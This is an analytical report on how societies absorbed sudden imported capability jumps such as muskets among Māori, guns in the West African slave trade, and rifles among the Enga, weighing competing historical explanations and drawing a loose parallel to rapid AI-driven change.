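# How societies have absorbed sudden jumps in capability: the historical evidence and its bearing on AI

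## What the question is and which cases bear on it

Societies have often acquired powerful technologies that other people invented. In 1543 a Japanese lord bought two matchlock guns from Portuguese traders, and guns later played a large part in Japan's civil wars. Native peoples of the Great Plains of North America took up riding after Spanish colonists brought horses to the continent. In 1990 young Enga men in the highlands of Papua New Guinea began fighting their clan wars with shotguns and M-16 assault rifles instead of bows and arrows.

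The outcomes varied widely. Japan's civil wars ended in a single government and more than two centuries of internal peace. Māori tribes in New Zealand, who bought muskets from European traders in the early nineteenth century, fought one another for about twenty years. The Enga lost thousands of people over some fifteen years before the killing declined. Historians, anthropologists and economists disagree about the reasons. The question is what decides whether a society that suddenly gains a new power falls into long wars, comes under one ruler or reaches peace.

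The question also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho explores a worst case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He names the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. The older cases offer a partial parallel to such rapid change, because people who received guns or horses from abroad met the finished result of a long development elsewhere. The historian Stephen Morillo points out that gunpowder weapons developed in Europe over several hundred years, whereas developed ones reached Japan in one identifiable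 year.

### What counts as a capability jump

An episode counts as a capability jump if a technology from outside a society spread within about a generation and, in that time, greatly increased what the society could do.

Causes are easier to work out when a technology comes from outside. When people invent a weapon themselves, it is hard to tell whether the weapon changed their society or a society already changing produced the weapon. Japan's case is clearer because guns first arrived there by accident. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a history from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, reports that the Portuguese landed on the island of Tanegashima to shelter from a storm. The island's lord at once ordered a local sword maker to copy the two Portuguese guns, but a technology still counts as coming from outside if the society later makes it for itself. Only the first arrival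 is an accident, though. After it, chiefs and merchants go looking for more, and the rich and well connected usually get most.

Whether a jump in capability is large enough to count is a matter of judgement, but the arrival of horses on the Plains easily qualifies. "It's the equivalent of the airplane," says the archaeologist Carlton Shield Chief Gover, a member of the Pawnee Nation, in Bunk's *Horse Nations*. In *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures*, Hämäläinen (2003) explains that the only domestic animals on the Plains before horses were dogs, whose owners had to obtain meat to feed them. Horses eat grass, the region's greatest source of energy, so riders could use that energy directly for hunting, moving camp, trading and war.

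Muskets are a less obvious case. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, describes the first ones that traders sold to Māori as unreliable and slow to reload. Around 1807 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle and lost to opponents with traditional weapons. The jump in capability came about ten years later, when Ngāpuhi had many guns.

The test of speed separates a jump from ordinary change. Hämäläinen credits the Comanches with mastering mounted nomadism, hunting and warfare within a generation of their arrival on the southern Plains. The sweet potato changed Enga society too slowly to pass the test. It reached the Enga through local trade some 350 to 400 years ago and had large effects, allowing them to raise large surpluses of pigs. But Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu's *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* traces those effects across many generations,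 in which the Enga built new rituals and exchange networks that produced "complexity rather than chaos". When rifles arrived, the Enga had only a few years to adjust.

The spread of guns in West Africa is a borderline case of a sudden jump. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, reports that the reliable flintlock was replacing the older matchlock by the 1680s and had begun to change how armies fought by the 1690s. That was fast, but the number of guns shipped took longer to grow. Britain's Royal African Company shipped 2,615 firearms a year in the early 1680s, and British shipments reached an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 a year by the end of the eighteenth century. Richards (1980), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century*, tentatively puts imports into the Gold and Slave Coasts alone at 180,000 a year by 1730.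 If he is right, most of the growth came within about two generations.

This report measures a society's adjustment time from when people adopt a technology, which may be long after they first see it. According to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), a summary of research by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the Enga lawyer Nitze Pupu, the Enga had earlier refused to use guns in war because they wanted to avoid carnage. The starting date for horses is disputed. A study in *Science* that Shield Chief Gover co-wrote dates their effect on Native peoples much earlier than historians had thought, which would mean some tribes had longer to adjust.

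### How to judge an outcome

Stabilisation means a lasting fall in deaths from fighting, with a working way to settle disputes. It does not require independence or fairness, so a conqueror who disarms everyone else may well stabilise a country. Four measures help in judging an outcome: deaths from fighting relative to population, whether the political order survived, how long any peace lasted, and whether the society later lost its independence.

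Death tolls are hard to compare directly because the societies differ so much in size. The Enga lost 4,816 people in about 500 wars between 1991 and 2010, or about 1 percent of a population of 400,000 to 500,000. For Māori, Te Ara's *The musket-wars period*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, gives a likely figure of around 20,000 deaths, and NZHistory puts the population at perhaps 100,000, which would mean a fifth of the people died. Spread over the main years of fighting, that is roughly 900 deaths a year per 100,000 Māori, against about 50 for the Enga. The true gap is probably smaller, since the Māori figure includes indirect deaths and nobody kept count at the time. But even if only a quarter of the Māori deaths occurred in the fighting itself, the rate would still be about four times the Enga rate.

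A count of deaths also leaves out other harm. The musket wars turned many Māori into slaves or refugees. The transatlantic slave trade carried more than 13 million people from Africa, according to a total Whatley cites, and almost none of them would appear in a count of battle deaths.

A political order survives if the groups that governed themselves before the jump still do so afterwards in some recognisable form. The Jumanos, hunter-traders of the Texas Plains who were among the first Native people to ride horses, did not survive as a people, because Apaches annihilated some of their bands and absorbed the others. Most Māori tribes survived, though the wars changed the boundaries between them.

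Whether a peace looks successful depends on when one judges it. In 2012 the Enga looked like a clear success, because the average number of deaths per war had fallen from 19 in the early 1990s to five. In February 2024, PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024) reported heavy fighting again in Papua New Guinea. Peace accords followed that July, but Devpolicy Blog's *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (2025) records a new outbreak in the Wapenamanda area of Enga in August 2025. A year later, Dumavi's *IPATAS BACKS GUN AMNESTY IN ENGA PROVINCE* (2026) reported that the provincial governor supported a national gun amnesty.

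Later loss of independence should be counted because a jump in capability may leave a society weaker against outsiders even after the fighting inside it has ended. This measure does not fit every case. When the Enga began using rifles in their wars, for example, they were already part of Papua New Guinea, which had become independent of Australia in 1975.

Whether the outcome in Hawai‘i was good depends on the measure. Between 1782 and 1812 the chief Kamehameha I conquered and united the islands. Many people have attributed his success to European weapons and ideas, and D'Arcy re-examines that explanation in *Warfare and state formation in Hawaii*. The outcome was good by the measure of peace, since the long wars among rival chiefs largely ended, but bad by the measure of political survival for those chiefs, who lost their separate domains. The kingdom kept its independence for about eighty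 years, until a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew its queen in 1893. The United States annexed the islands in 1898.

### The main cases

Seven cases show the range of outcomes. Historians have written most about the jumps that ended in upheaval, so the well-documented cases are probably more violent than jumps in general.

| Place | Technology | Dates | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
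| Japan | Matchlock guns | 1543 to early 1600s | Civil wars end under the Tokugawa shogunate, which restricts weapons and lasts until 1868 | MLIT |
| Great Plains, North America | Horses | About 1650 to the 1870s | Comanches drive Apaches from the southern Plains by the early 1760s; horse economies later come under strain, and the United States conquers the region | Hämäläinen |
| West Africa | Flintlock guns | 1680s to 1807 | Large militarised states grow up on the export of slaves | Richards; Whatley |
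| Hawai‘i | Muskets and cannon | 1782 to 1812 | One chief unites the islands; the kingdom later loses its independence | D'Arcy |
| New Zealand (Māori) | Muskets | 1818 to 1840 | Perhaps 20,000 deaths and new tribal boundaries, then wars with the British Crown | Te Ara |
| Japan, Meiji era | Western industry, rifles and artillery | From 1868 | The samurai lose their position; the country keeps its independence | Carvalho |
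| Papua New Guinea (Enga) | Shotguns and assault rifles | From 1990 | 4,816 deaths by 2010, decline from 2005, renewed fighting in the 2020s | University of Utah; Devpolicy Blog |

Japan appears twice because it went through two jumps under very different governments. In the Meiji case, which began with the restoration of imperial rule in 1868, the state imported the new technology, and one class, the samurai, lost the most while the country grew stronger. Carvalho remarks that the samurai, with the finest swords ever made, were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

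### First-mover advantage, arms races, parity and state capacity

First-mover advantage is the edge a group has when it gets a new technology before its rivals, and it lasts only until they catch up. The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika gained this advantage in 1821, when he acquired 300 muskets, and over the next few years he led large armies against tribes further south. But owning a weapon first helps little if people cannot yet use it well, as Ngāpuhi's defeat in 1807 showed.

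In an arms race, rivals acquire weapons because the others are doing so. Two neighbouring tribes might both prefer to spend their labour on food, but if one buys muskets, the other must buy them too or risk defeat. Even if neither has any, each has a reason to buy first because it cannot be sure that the other will hold back. Both end up armed, poorer and no safer than before. Something close to this happened in New Zealand. Keane, in *Musket wars*, describes tribes that had to raise more pigs and potatoes to pay for guns and went back to normal work once they had enough. Many had tried to stay out of the fighting, and Watters, in a history of the same wars, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and escape among their methods.

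Parity means that rivals hold roughly equal amounts of the new technology. According to NZHistory, easy victories ended in New Zealand once all the tribes had muskets. Parity does not necessarily bring peace, since two equally armed sides may go on killing each other for years.

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, enforce its rules and control armed force. The Tokugawa shogunate had a great deal of it and could limit the manufacture and possession of guns. Papua New Guinea's government had very little in Enga in the 1990s, when fighters got high-powered rifles from businessmen and politicians and even through the state's police and army.

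### The five explanations

One explanation is that a new weapon makes attacking worthwhile, so the group that has it attacks, and everyone else must arm or be defeated. Another is outside trade, best known from the gun-slave cycle in West Africa, where captors used imported guns to take slaves and sold the slaves to buy more guns. Other scholars stress a single controlling authority, a ruler who defeats rivals and then keeps weapons out of their hands. Morillo similarly reads the Japanese evidence as pointing more to stronger government than to guns. A further explanation is peacemaking institutions. In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu credit the fall in Enga deaths to elders who adapted customary courts and compensation payments, the goods one group gives another to end a feud over deaths or injuries. The last explanation is economic and environmental strain, in which a technology changes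 how people make their living and leads them to compete for land, grass or game, as Hämäläinen argues horses did on the Plains.

Most specialists combine these explanations. The historians Angela Ballara and James Belich, whom NZHistory cites, hold that potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed in New Zealand than muskets did, because surplus potatoes fed war parties on long campaigns. Te Ara adds that women and slaves could grow potatoes, which freed men to fight, and that tribes sold the surplus to buy guns. Wiessner attributes the Enga peace to economic exhaustion, the village courts, and Christianity as an ideology that supported the settlement. D'Arcy's *Transforming Hawai‘i*, on the same unification of the islands, weighs coercion against consent and local causes against European ones.

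The explanations still lead to different predictions. If weapons alone decided the outcome, societies that received similar guns should have fared alike, but sixteenth-century Japan and nineteenth-century New Zealand did not. One could defend the weapons explanation by arguing that guns reward whoever can already field a large, drilled army, but then government is part of the explanation too. If peace required a single authority, deaths among the Enga should not have fallen after 2005, since no ruler had disarmed the clans. How strongly this case counts depends on how much weight one gives to the state's sanction of the village courts. If outside trade drove the violence, it should have eased when foreign demand did.

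## The case for weapons and arms races as the cause: muskets in New Zealand

New Zealand is the strongest support for the view that a new weapon can cause a long war. On this view, the Musket Wars broke out because one tribe got guns before its rivals, and spread because everyone else then had to arm or face defeat. *The Musket Wars*, a documentary by the New Zealand public broadcaster RNZ, quotes the historian James Belich, who argues that the wars began when only some Māori had muskets and potatoes and "stopped when and because everyone had them". If he is right, we should find that the first attackers lived closest to European ships, that their victims lacked guns, and that the fighting faded as guns spread.

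Māori lived in hapū, or sub-tribes, and related hapū made up an iwi, or tribe. War parties often formed to seek utu, the restoring of balance after a wrong. A gift, a marriage or a killing could restore the balance. RNZ points out that a defeated group sometimes sought utu from people with no part in the original quarrel, so one raid could set off further wars far away.

### From Moremonui to the Chatham Islands

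Muskets gave little advantage in their first battle. In 1807 or 1808 about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, an iwi of the far north, marched against Ngāti Whātua and Te Roroa with a handful of guns. The defenders ambushed them at Moremonui as they settled down to eat. According to RNZ, the Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga told his men to drop to the ground when Ngāpuhi raised their muskets. The shots passed overhead, and his warriors closed in before anyone could reload.

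Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers died, as did the Ngāpuhi war leader Pōkaia. Hongi now had an obligation to avenge them. In *Hongi Hika*, her entry on him in the national dictionary of biography, the historian Angela Ballara (1990) writes that later campaigns in the north convinced him that muskets would work if he had enough of them. Ballara's work is also the main challenge to the weapons explanation.

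To get muskets, Hongi needed ships to call. In 1814 he went to Sydney and encouraged the chaplain Samuel Marsden to found a mission in the Bay of Islands, Ngāpuhi's main harbour. The missionaries annoyed him by refusing to sell or even repair muskets, but he protected them because the bay's reputation for safety attracted traders who did sell guns. Other chiefs complained to Marsden about Hongi's monopoly. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper 2022), a study of the trade between Sydney and New Zealand, also finds that Ngāpuhi held a near monopoly on firearms because the Bay of Islands was the most popular port for European ships.

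The large campaigns began in 1818. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* describes a war party that destroyed 50 villages as far away as Tolaga Bay, on the east coast, and brought back about 2,000 captives. Even then, Ngāpuhi had few guns by later standards. British naval visitors estimated that Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands had just 500 muskets in 1820, according to Bentley's *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (1997).

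That year Hongi sailed to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall. He helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met George IV, who gave him a suit of armour. On the way home, in Sydney, he exchanged most of his presents for the 300 muskets with which he began the next round of campaigns. The number is uncertain, as an older biography on Te Ara (2009) reports that the 2,000 warriors who set out later in 1821 had 1,000 muskets.

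Hongi's forces then defeated one iwi after another. In 1821 they took the fortified villages, or pā, of Mauinaina, near modern Auckland, and Te Tōtara, near Thames. In 1822 about 3,000 warriors attacked Mātakitaki, where some 5,000 Waikato people were sheltering. According to RNZ, musket fire from across the river caused a panic. A bridge over a deep ditch collapsed under the people trying to escape, and many died in the crush before Ngāpuhi entered the pā. The next year Hongi's men hauled their canoes overland for 12 days to reach Mokoia, an island in Lake Rotorua. In 1825 Ngāpuhi finally defeated Ngāti Whātua at Te Ika-ā-ranganui, some 17 years after Moremonui.

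Cheap, inaccurate muskets won these battles for two main reasons. Fitzpatrick (2004), in *Food, warfare and the impact of Atlantic capitalism in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, explains that defenders of a traditional pā stood on high platforms to throw stones and other missiles down on attackers. The platforms only made them easy targets for warriors firing in volleys. The other reason was fear. Ballara writes that tribes who had only heard of the new weapons dreaded them, and that panic contributed much to Ngāpuhi's victories.

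The arms race began in the Bay of Islands, where Hongi's neighbours bought muskets to defend themselves against his hapū. The heavily armed northern tribes then attacked people further south, who had few muskets or none and had to find them quickly or move away. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because nobody could count on Ngāpuhi to leave them alone once it was stronger.

The wars spread further as displaced people took land elsewhere. In 1822 musket-armed rivals from Waikato drove the chief Te Rauparaha and his iwi, Ngāti Toa, out of their home at Kāwhia. He gathered two to three thousand people from several iwi, led them south to the country around modern Wellington, and seized land there. From 1827 his forces crossed to the South Island and devastated settlements of its main iwi, Ngāi Tahu. Hongi's guns had helped start a war that now harmed people who had never fought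 him.

The last large invasion was of Rēkohu, the Chatham Islands. In 1835 disputes over resources among Te Rauparaha's allies led two of them, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to sail there. The Moriori who lived on the islands were pacifists, descended from early Māori settlers, and had developed in isolation for perhaps five or six centuries. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By then most mainland tribes had muskets, so an attacker could no longer expect an easy victory there, but on Rēkohu guns still gave one side an overwhelming advantage.

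### How pigs and potatoes paid for guns

Māori had little money, so they paid in food, flax, timber and labour. Fitzpatrick gives the reported price of one musket in pigs or in baskets of potatoes:

| Date | Pigs | Baskets of potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1814–15 | 8 | 150 |
| 1818–19 | 25 | no figure |
| About 1820 | 15 | 200 |
| 1827 | 10 | 120 |

At the 1820 price, 300 muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets of potatoes or 4,500 pigs. Hongi instead paid with gifts he had received from the English upper class, which helps to explain how one journey could change the balance of power. The price of a musket in pigs had tripled by the time the big campaigns began, then fell by more than half. This would fit a rush of buyers followed by a rush of sellers, but there are too few figures to prove it.

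Everyone else had to grow what they traded for muskets, and captives did much of the work. Hongi had his captives grow potatoes with iron tools from the missionaries. The food they grew bought more guns, which were used to take more captives. This loop resembles the gun-slave cycle in West Africa, except that Māori captors mostly kept their captives and sold what they grew. The artist Augustus Earle, whose 1827 account appears in Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*, wrote that Ngāpuhi planted potatoes and reared hogs for firearms and "not for their own use or comfort". Some of Hongi's people starved while others sold pork and potatoes to the ships.

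Dealers also traded muskets for preserved, tattooed Māori heads, which European collectors and museums wanted. RNZ reports a rate of one musket for two heads. Captors tattooed and killed hundreds of people to sell their heads.

Demand continued because the guns were poorly made. Most were cheap models that manufacturers in Birmingham and elsewhere made for trade with non-European peoples. Bentley argues that traders preferred to sell bad guns because buyers would soon return for replacements. A tribe in the arms race therefore had to keep buying guns just to maintain its supply.

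### How many people died or lost their homes

The usual estimate is that the Musket Wars killed about 20,000 people, though some general accounts go up to 40,000. The demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai, in Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, attribute perhaps 700 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840 directly or indirectly to war, which comes to 21,000 over the thirty years. They put deaths from all causes at about 4,000 a year, so war accounted for roughly one in six, and disease killed far more Māori than muskets did.

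Reported death tolls for single battles vary widely. According to Ballara's *Taua* (2003), early writers turned 300 to 500 deaths at Kaiapoi into more than 1,400, and 60 deaths at Te Tōtara into 1,000. Some accounts say 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died at Te Ika-ā-ranganui, but Hongi himself said 100. Advocates of British rule spoke of 80,000 deaths in the wars as a whole. In *A partial history*, the historian Rawiri Taonui attributes the high figures to victors who wanted to look formidable and missionaries who wanted Britain to intervene.

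The total also depends on what counts as a war death. It normally includes people who died of illness, and war parties and refugees probably spread the new European infections. The size of the population is also uncertain. Most scholars now accept about 100,000 for 1769, but the NZ Herald notes that visitors' estimates for the 1820s ranged from 130,000 to more than 500,000. The figure of 20,000 deaths is best treated as a rough guess that could be wrong by many thousands in either direction.

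Captivity and flight affected at least as many people as the killing did. RNZ gives an estimate of 50,000 killed, injured, enslaved or forced to migrate, which would leave around 30,000 living victims if 20,000 died. Bentley counts forty major migrations. The area around modern Auckland, once the most densely settled part of the country, was mostly deserted between 1825 and 1835. Ballara warns against reading too much into empty land, because tribes commonly withdrew to safe places during trouble and later returned in large numbers. Even so, the migrations changed where tribes lived across the North Island, and Pool suggests they may have mattered more than the deaths.

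### Old scores and new crops

Ballara's main objection is that muskets did not cause the wars. War was already part of Māori politics, the last resort when peacemaking over an offence had failed. She argues in *Taua* that most of these wars continued existing quarrels and that Māori would have fought them without muskets. According to Taonui's review in *New Zealand Books*, her evidence is that long-distance expeditions took place before anyone had muskets, and that at least two tribes with relatively few muskets mounted them during the wars. She also thinks historians have exaggerated how far two ambitious men, Hongi and Te Rauparaha, drove events across the country.

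Hongi's conduct supports her in part. He named his muskets after Ngāpuhi defeats that he meant to avenge, and he almost never occupied the land of people he had beaten. Some missionaries encouraged the idea that he should become king, as Kamehameha had in Hawai‘i, but he used his muskets to pursue old aims. Armies may not have changed much in size either. Pond's *Martial arts*, a review of another history of the wars, rejects the idea that muskets led to larger fighting forces.

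Belich accepts that outside goods transformed the wars but thinks potatoes mattered more than guns, and he has suggested "Potato Wars" as a better name. Kūmara, the sweet potato that Māori already grew, did badly in the cold and was tapu, or sacred, which restricted who could tend it. The best gardeners were often the best warriors. Potatoes tolerated the cold and were not tapu, so warriors could leave the growing to others. Potatoes also kept well on long marches.

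The dates count against potatoes as the main cause. Fitzpatrick cites reports of "immense quantities" of potatoes in the northern Bay of Islands by 1805 and of large plantations at Bluff, at the far southern end of the country, by 1813. The great campaigns started only in 1818, in the north. Ngāpuhi's access to guns can explain why they attacked first, but a crop that already grew at both ends of the country cannot. Potatoes were still necessary, since without a surplus few tribes could have bought guns in quantity or fed a war party for months. Belich names both guns and potatoes in his own summary.

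Ballara's argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe New Zealand without muskets. She accepts that muskets led to more deaths and captives and greater dislocation, though not on the scale that most writers assume. Her earlier biography of Hongi also describes an arms race and a "spiral of war, trade and more war". Much of the dispute is therefore about what needs explaining. Old grievances explain why Ngāpuhi wanted to fight Ngāti Whātua, but not why it fought so many others so far away and with such success in the 1820s, since the grievances were older than that. NZHistory describes earlier wars as seasonal, often ritualised and usually killing few people.

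Taonui makes a similar reply in his review of *Taua*. He thinks Ballara may underrate the effect of a new weapon that only one side has, and he cites the very high prices Māori paid for muskets as evidence that they saw a real advantage in them. In his review of the other history, he adds that the imbalance in muskets worsened old conflicts and created new ones. The new conflicts are the hardest to reconcile with Ballara's account. Te Rauparaha's invasions and the attack on the Moriori grew out of migrations forced by armed neighbours, so it is hard to see how they would have happened in the same form without guns.

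Still, the musket was less decisive in battle than its reputation suggests. The historian Tom Brooking, cited in NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, calls it awkward and unreliable at more than 50 metres. D'Arcy, quoted by RNZ, finds examples across the Pacific of warriors rushing musketeers who were reloading, as Ngāti Whātua did at Moremonui. Matthew Wright's history of the wars, discussed in New Zealand Books' *Guns and Utu*, denies that muskets were their "sole cause and driver" and gives much of the blame to a new economy of production for trade. The evidence best supports a limited version of the weapons explanation, in which unequal access to muskets turned local feuds into a countrywide war, but the quarrels arose from custom, and potatoes fed and financed the armies.

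### How the wars ended

Ngāpuhi's advantage lasted less than ten years. NZHistory dates the end of its dominance to 1825, and RNZ to 1828. Hongi died of a musket wound in 1828, and that year Te Wherowhero, the Waikato chief he had routed at Mātakitaki, began leading successful war parties north. In 1833 and 1834 Ngāi Tahu, who were recovering by then, sent two expeditions the length of the South Island against Ngāti Toa.

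Guns kept arriving as the fighting declined. Hepburn-Roper, working from shipping lists in Sydney newspapers, finds that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s, or about one for every four or five people if Māori had bought them all. The unequal spread of guns fits the rise and fall of the fighting much better than their number does, though this does not show that an equal spread would bring peace elsewhere.

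Fighting continued for a time after both sides had muskets. Bentley divides the wars into a phase of raids, a phase of large battles between muskets and traditional weapons, and a phase in the 1830s when both sides had guns. Quick victories became less likely as builders of pā replaced the exposed platforms with trenches and rifle pits and covered the stockades with thick flax matting that stopped bullets. Volley fire, which had helped attackers when only they had guns, now helped the defenders, so an expedition could use up a year's surplus and achieve nothing.

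According to NZHistory's *End of the wars*, tribal economies eventually could no longer support war on this scale, and some of the original reasons for fighting no longer applied. Wright also attributes the slow ending to social exhaustion rather than conversion. This explanation overlaps with the spread of guns, since tribes tired of war partly because they could no longer win it.

Other writers give Christianity a larger part. Newman (2022), in *Peace-making in the Musket Wars*, disputes that exhaustion ended the wars and presents forgiveness as the "circuit-breaker" in the cycle of revenge. Some striking cases support this view. Wiremu Tāmihana, a chief of Ngāti Hauā who had fought in the 1820s, converted in the 1830s and became a pacifist who settled feuds. In 1834 Piripi Taumata-a-Kura, a Christian from the east coast, had his side fight under rules against cannibalism and the killing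 of wounded prisoners. But missionaries had been in the country since 1814, and for many years the warring chiefs ignored them. Their influence grew when the chiefs already had reasons to stop. Christianity therefore explains how some groups made peace, and why it lasted, better than it explains why the large campaigns ceased.

Māori also had their own ways of making peace. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking women it had captured, and Hongi's niece married Te Wherowhero's brother. The marriage made peace between the two hapū but did not keep Te Wherowhero from fighting in the north six years later. Such agreements worked both before muskets and during the wars, but they bound only particular groups, and no authority could bind everyone. Once rivals could no longer win decisively, they looked for ways to settle without losing face, and the old methods became more useful.

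The final expedition, in 1845, shows how that could work. A war party of Ngāti Tūwharetoa was marching to attack a pā in South Taranaki when the Anglican bishop and a British major persuaded both sides not to fight. The warriors fired their muskets into the air and went home. Most of the fighting had ended before Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840, so British rule cannot be the main reason for the peace.

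### The boundaries of 1840

The wars helped bring about British annexation. British officials were uneasy that traders had helped arm the tribes, and missionaries lobbied for a treaty partly because they hoped Britain would stop the fighting. In 1840 many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the Crown. The depopulated areas were then among the first places where settlers established themselves. Ngāti Whātua, still wary of Ngāpuhi, invited the new government to Auckland. Between 1844 and 1857 Ngāi Tahu, which had shrunk to fewer than 2,000 people, sold almost all of the South Island, partly because it feared that its northern rivals would sell the land first. The Musket Wars weakened later Māori independence more than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

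The wars also left a legal problem. The Native Land Court, which Parliament set up in the 1860s, generally based ownership on who had held the land in 1840. That date came soon after the migrations, so the rule favoured tribes that had gained land in the wars over those still in exile. Some iwi have since argued before the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, that muskets allowed others to take their land unfairly. The lawyer Ron Crosby argued in his history of the wars that the 1840 boundaries should not be the basis of claims to land won with muskets.

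Taonui doubts that older lines would be fairer, though he accepts that the Crown's lines made shifting relations between tribes look fixed. He argues that tribes had negotiated, intermarried and merged at least as often as they had destroyed one another, and had probably reached a new balance by 1840 or were close to it. Almost any Māori today could claim descent from several of the groups. He also thinks that reopening the old boundaries could set Māori against one another, even though their larger losses came later and were caused by the Crown. He allows that Crosby's argument might apply in the Chatham Islands.

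## The case for outside trade as the cause: guns and slaves in West Africa

Māori tribes paid for muskets mainly with food, flax and timber. In West Africa, the Europeans who sold guns mainly wanted enslaved people in return, to work on plantations in the Americas. Several historians argue that this demand, more than the guns themselves, decided what happened there. The Guyanese historian Walter Rodney made the best-known case for this in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). He argued that studying the slave trade means measuring "social violence rather than trade in the normal sense of the word".

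On this view, a buyer of captives rewards whoever is best at seizing people by force. If the buyer also pays in guns, the trade gives people both a reason to attack others and the means to do it. It also gives them no natural point to stop. A Māori tribe could go back to normal work once it had enough muskets, but ships came to West Africa for more captives every year for well over a century.

### How the cycle worked

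Europeans sold few guns in Africa before the late seventeenth century because the matchlock worked badly in a tropical climate and the Catholic Church prohibited selling guns to non-Christians. According to Whatley, Protestant traders were not bound by this rule. The Dutch were the first to sell guns in large numbers, followed by the English and then the Portuguese, who feared losing business. By the 1680s most slave ships bound for Africa carried firearms.

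The gun-slave cycle began when a ship arrived with cloth, iron bars, rum, cowrie shells, guns and gunpowder. Merchants and rulers on the coast exchanged captives for these goods, and some of the guns passed inland to armies, bandits and kidnappers. A musket ball could go through a shield that stopped arrows, and through the forest undergrowth where people hid. Guns also made it easier for guards to march captives to the coast. The captors sold these people for more guns and powder, and had to keep buying because powder spoiled quickly in damp air.

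In 1974 the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn argued that the raids drew nearby states into an arms race. Defence without firearms was precarious, a state needed exports to get them, and the only export in great demand was slaves. If a ruler refused to sell captives, his neighbours would still buy guns and go raiding, and his own subjects, now poorly armed, would be the easiest people to take. Each ruler was therefore safer taking part whatever the others did, a situation that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. No authority on the coast could enforce a general refusal.

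Futa Jallon, a state that Muslim leaders founded in the highlands of modern Guinea in the 1720s, shows the pressure to sell slaves for guns. Guns were still rare there in 1794, while nearly all of its Susu neighbours, who lived closer to the coast, had them. Its leaders were ready to sell many slaves to arm themselves against their enemies. *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn 2017) reports that King Afonso of Kongo tried to end the trade in 1526 and failed. Small communities had a few other options. They built walls, moved to rugged country or paid tribute to a stronger power, but some had to pay the tribute in slaves.

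European traders were in a similar trap, since a merchant who would not sell guns lost business to one who would. When Britain banned private exports of arms and gunpowder in 1756, at the start of the Seven Years' War, Liverpool merchants told the government that they could not trade with Africa without them, and by October they had an exemption. In 1730 the head of the Dutch fort at Elmina, on the Gold Coast, had already reported that guns and powder had caused terrible wars among the local rulers, and that the hope of easy profit "makes them forget all labor".

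### How many guns arrived

*The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807* (Inikori 1977) estimates that Britain shipped 150,000 to 200,000 guns a year by the end of the eighteenth century. Comparing this with the Royal African Company's 2,615 a year overstates the trade's growth, at sixty or seventy times, because the company was only one seller and the Dutch were already selling many guns. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate that total shipments to Africa rose tenfold in a century.

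| Estimate by | What it covers | Period | Guns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltis and Jennings | All shipments to Africa | 1680s | 20,000 |
| Richards | Gold and Slave Coasts only | By 1730 | 180,000 |
| Inikori | All shipments to West Africa | 1750–1807 | 283,000 to 394,000 |
| Eltis and Jennings | All shipments to Africa | 1780s | 200,000 |

The estimates for the late eighteenth century differ by as much as a factor of two. Richards thinks Inikori probably put England's share too low, because merchants in other countries bought English guns and shipped them to West Africa from their own ports.

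Inikori's more telling evidence is that slave sellers strongly preferred guns, while ivory sellers had a much weaker preference and food sellers showed no special interest. This counts against some historians' suggestion that Africans used the guns mainly to protect crops from animals, since the people selling crops should then have been the ones asking for guns. Gunpowder was also worth far more in Africa than British prices suggest. It made up at most about a tenth of the British cargo by Whatley's count, but as much as 40 percent of imports when valued in African currencies, according to the Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*.

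### Asante and its neighbours

In the late seventeenth century the strongest state inland from the Gold Coast, in modern Ghana, was Denkyira, which sold gold and war captives for guns. Several Akan clans further inland formed the Asante confederation to protect themselves from Denkyira and won their independence in 1701. Whatley links the victory closely to Asante's success in getting firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana.

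Changes in prices helped these states grow. Richards finds that slave prices trebled on the Gold and Slave Coasts between 1680 and 1720, while guns became much cheaper. In 1682 a male slave sold for two Dutch muskets. Some records from after 1700 list 24 to 32 guns per slave, without specifying the type. A ruler with captives to sell could therefore arm many more men than his grandfather could. Akwamu, another state in the region, could field 12,000 musketeers in the early eighteenth century.

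Unlike Ngāpuhi in New Zealand, Asante was also able to keep its advantage, because it banned the movement of arms northward and so prevented the peoples it controlled there from catching up. The trade gave Asante a strong government and its subjects some safety from raids, while weaker neighbours paid tribute or had people taken and sold as slaves at the coast.

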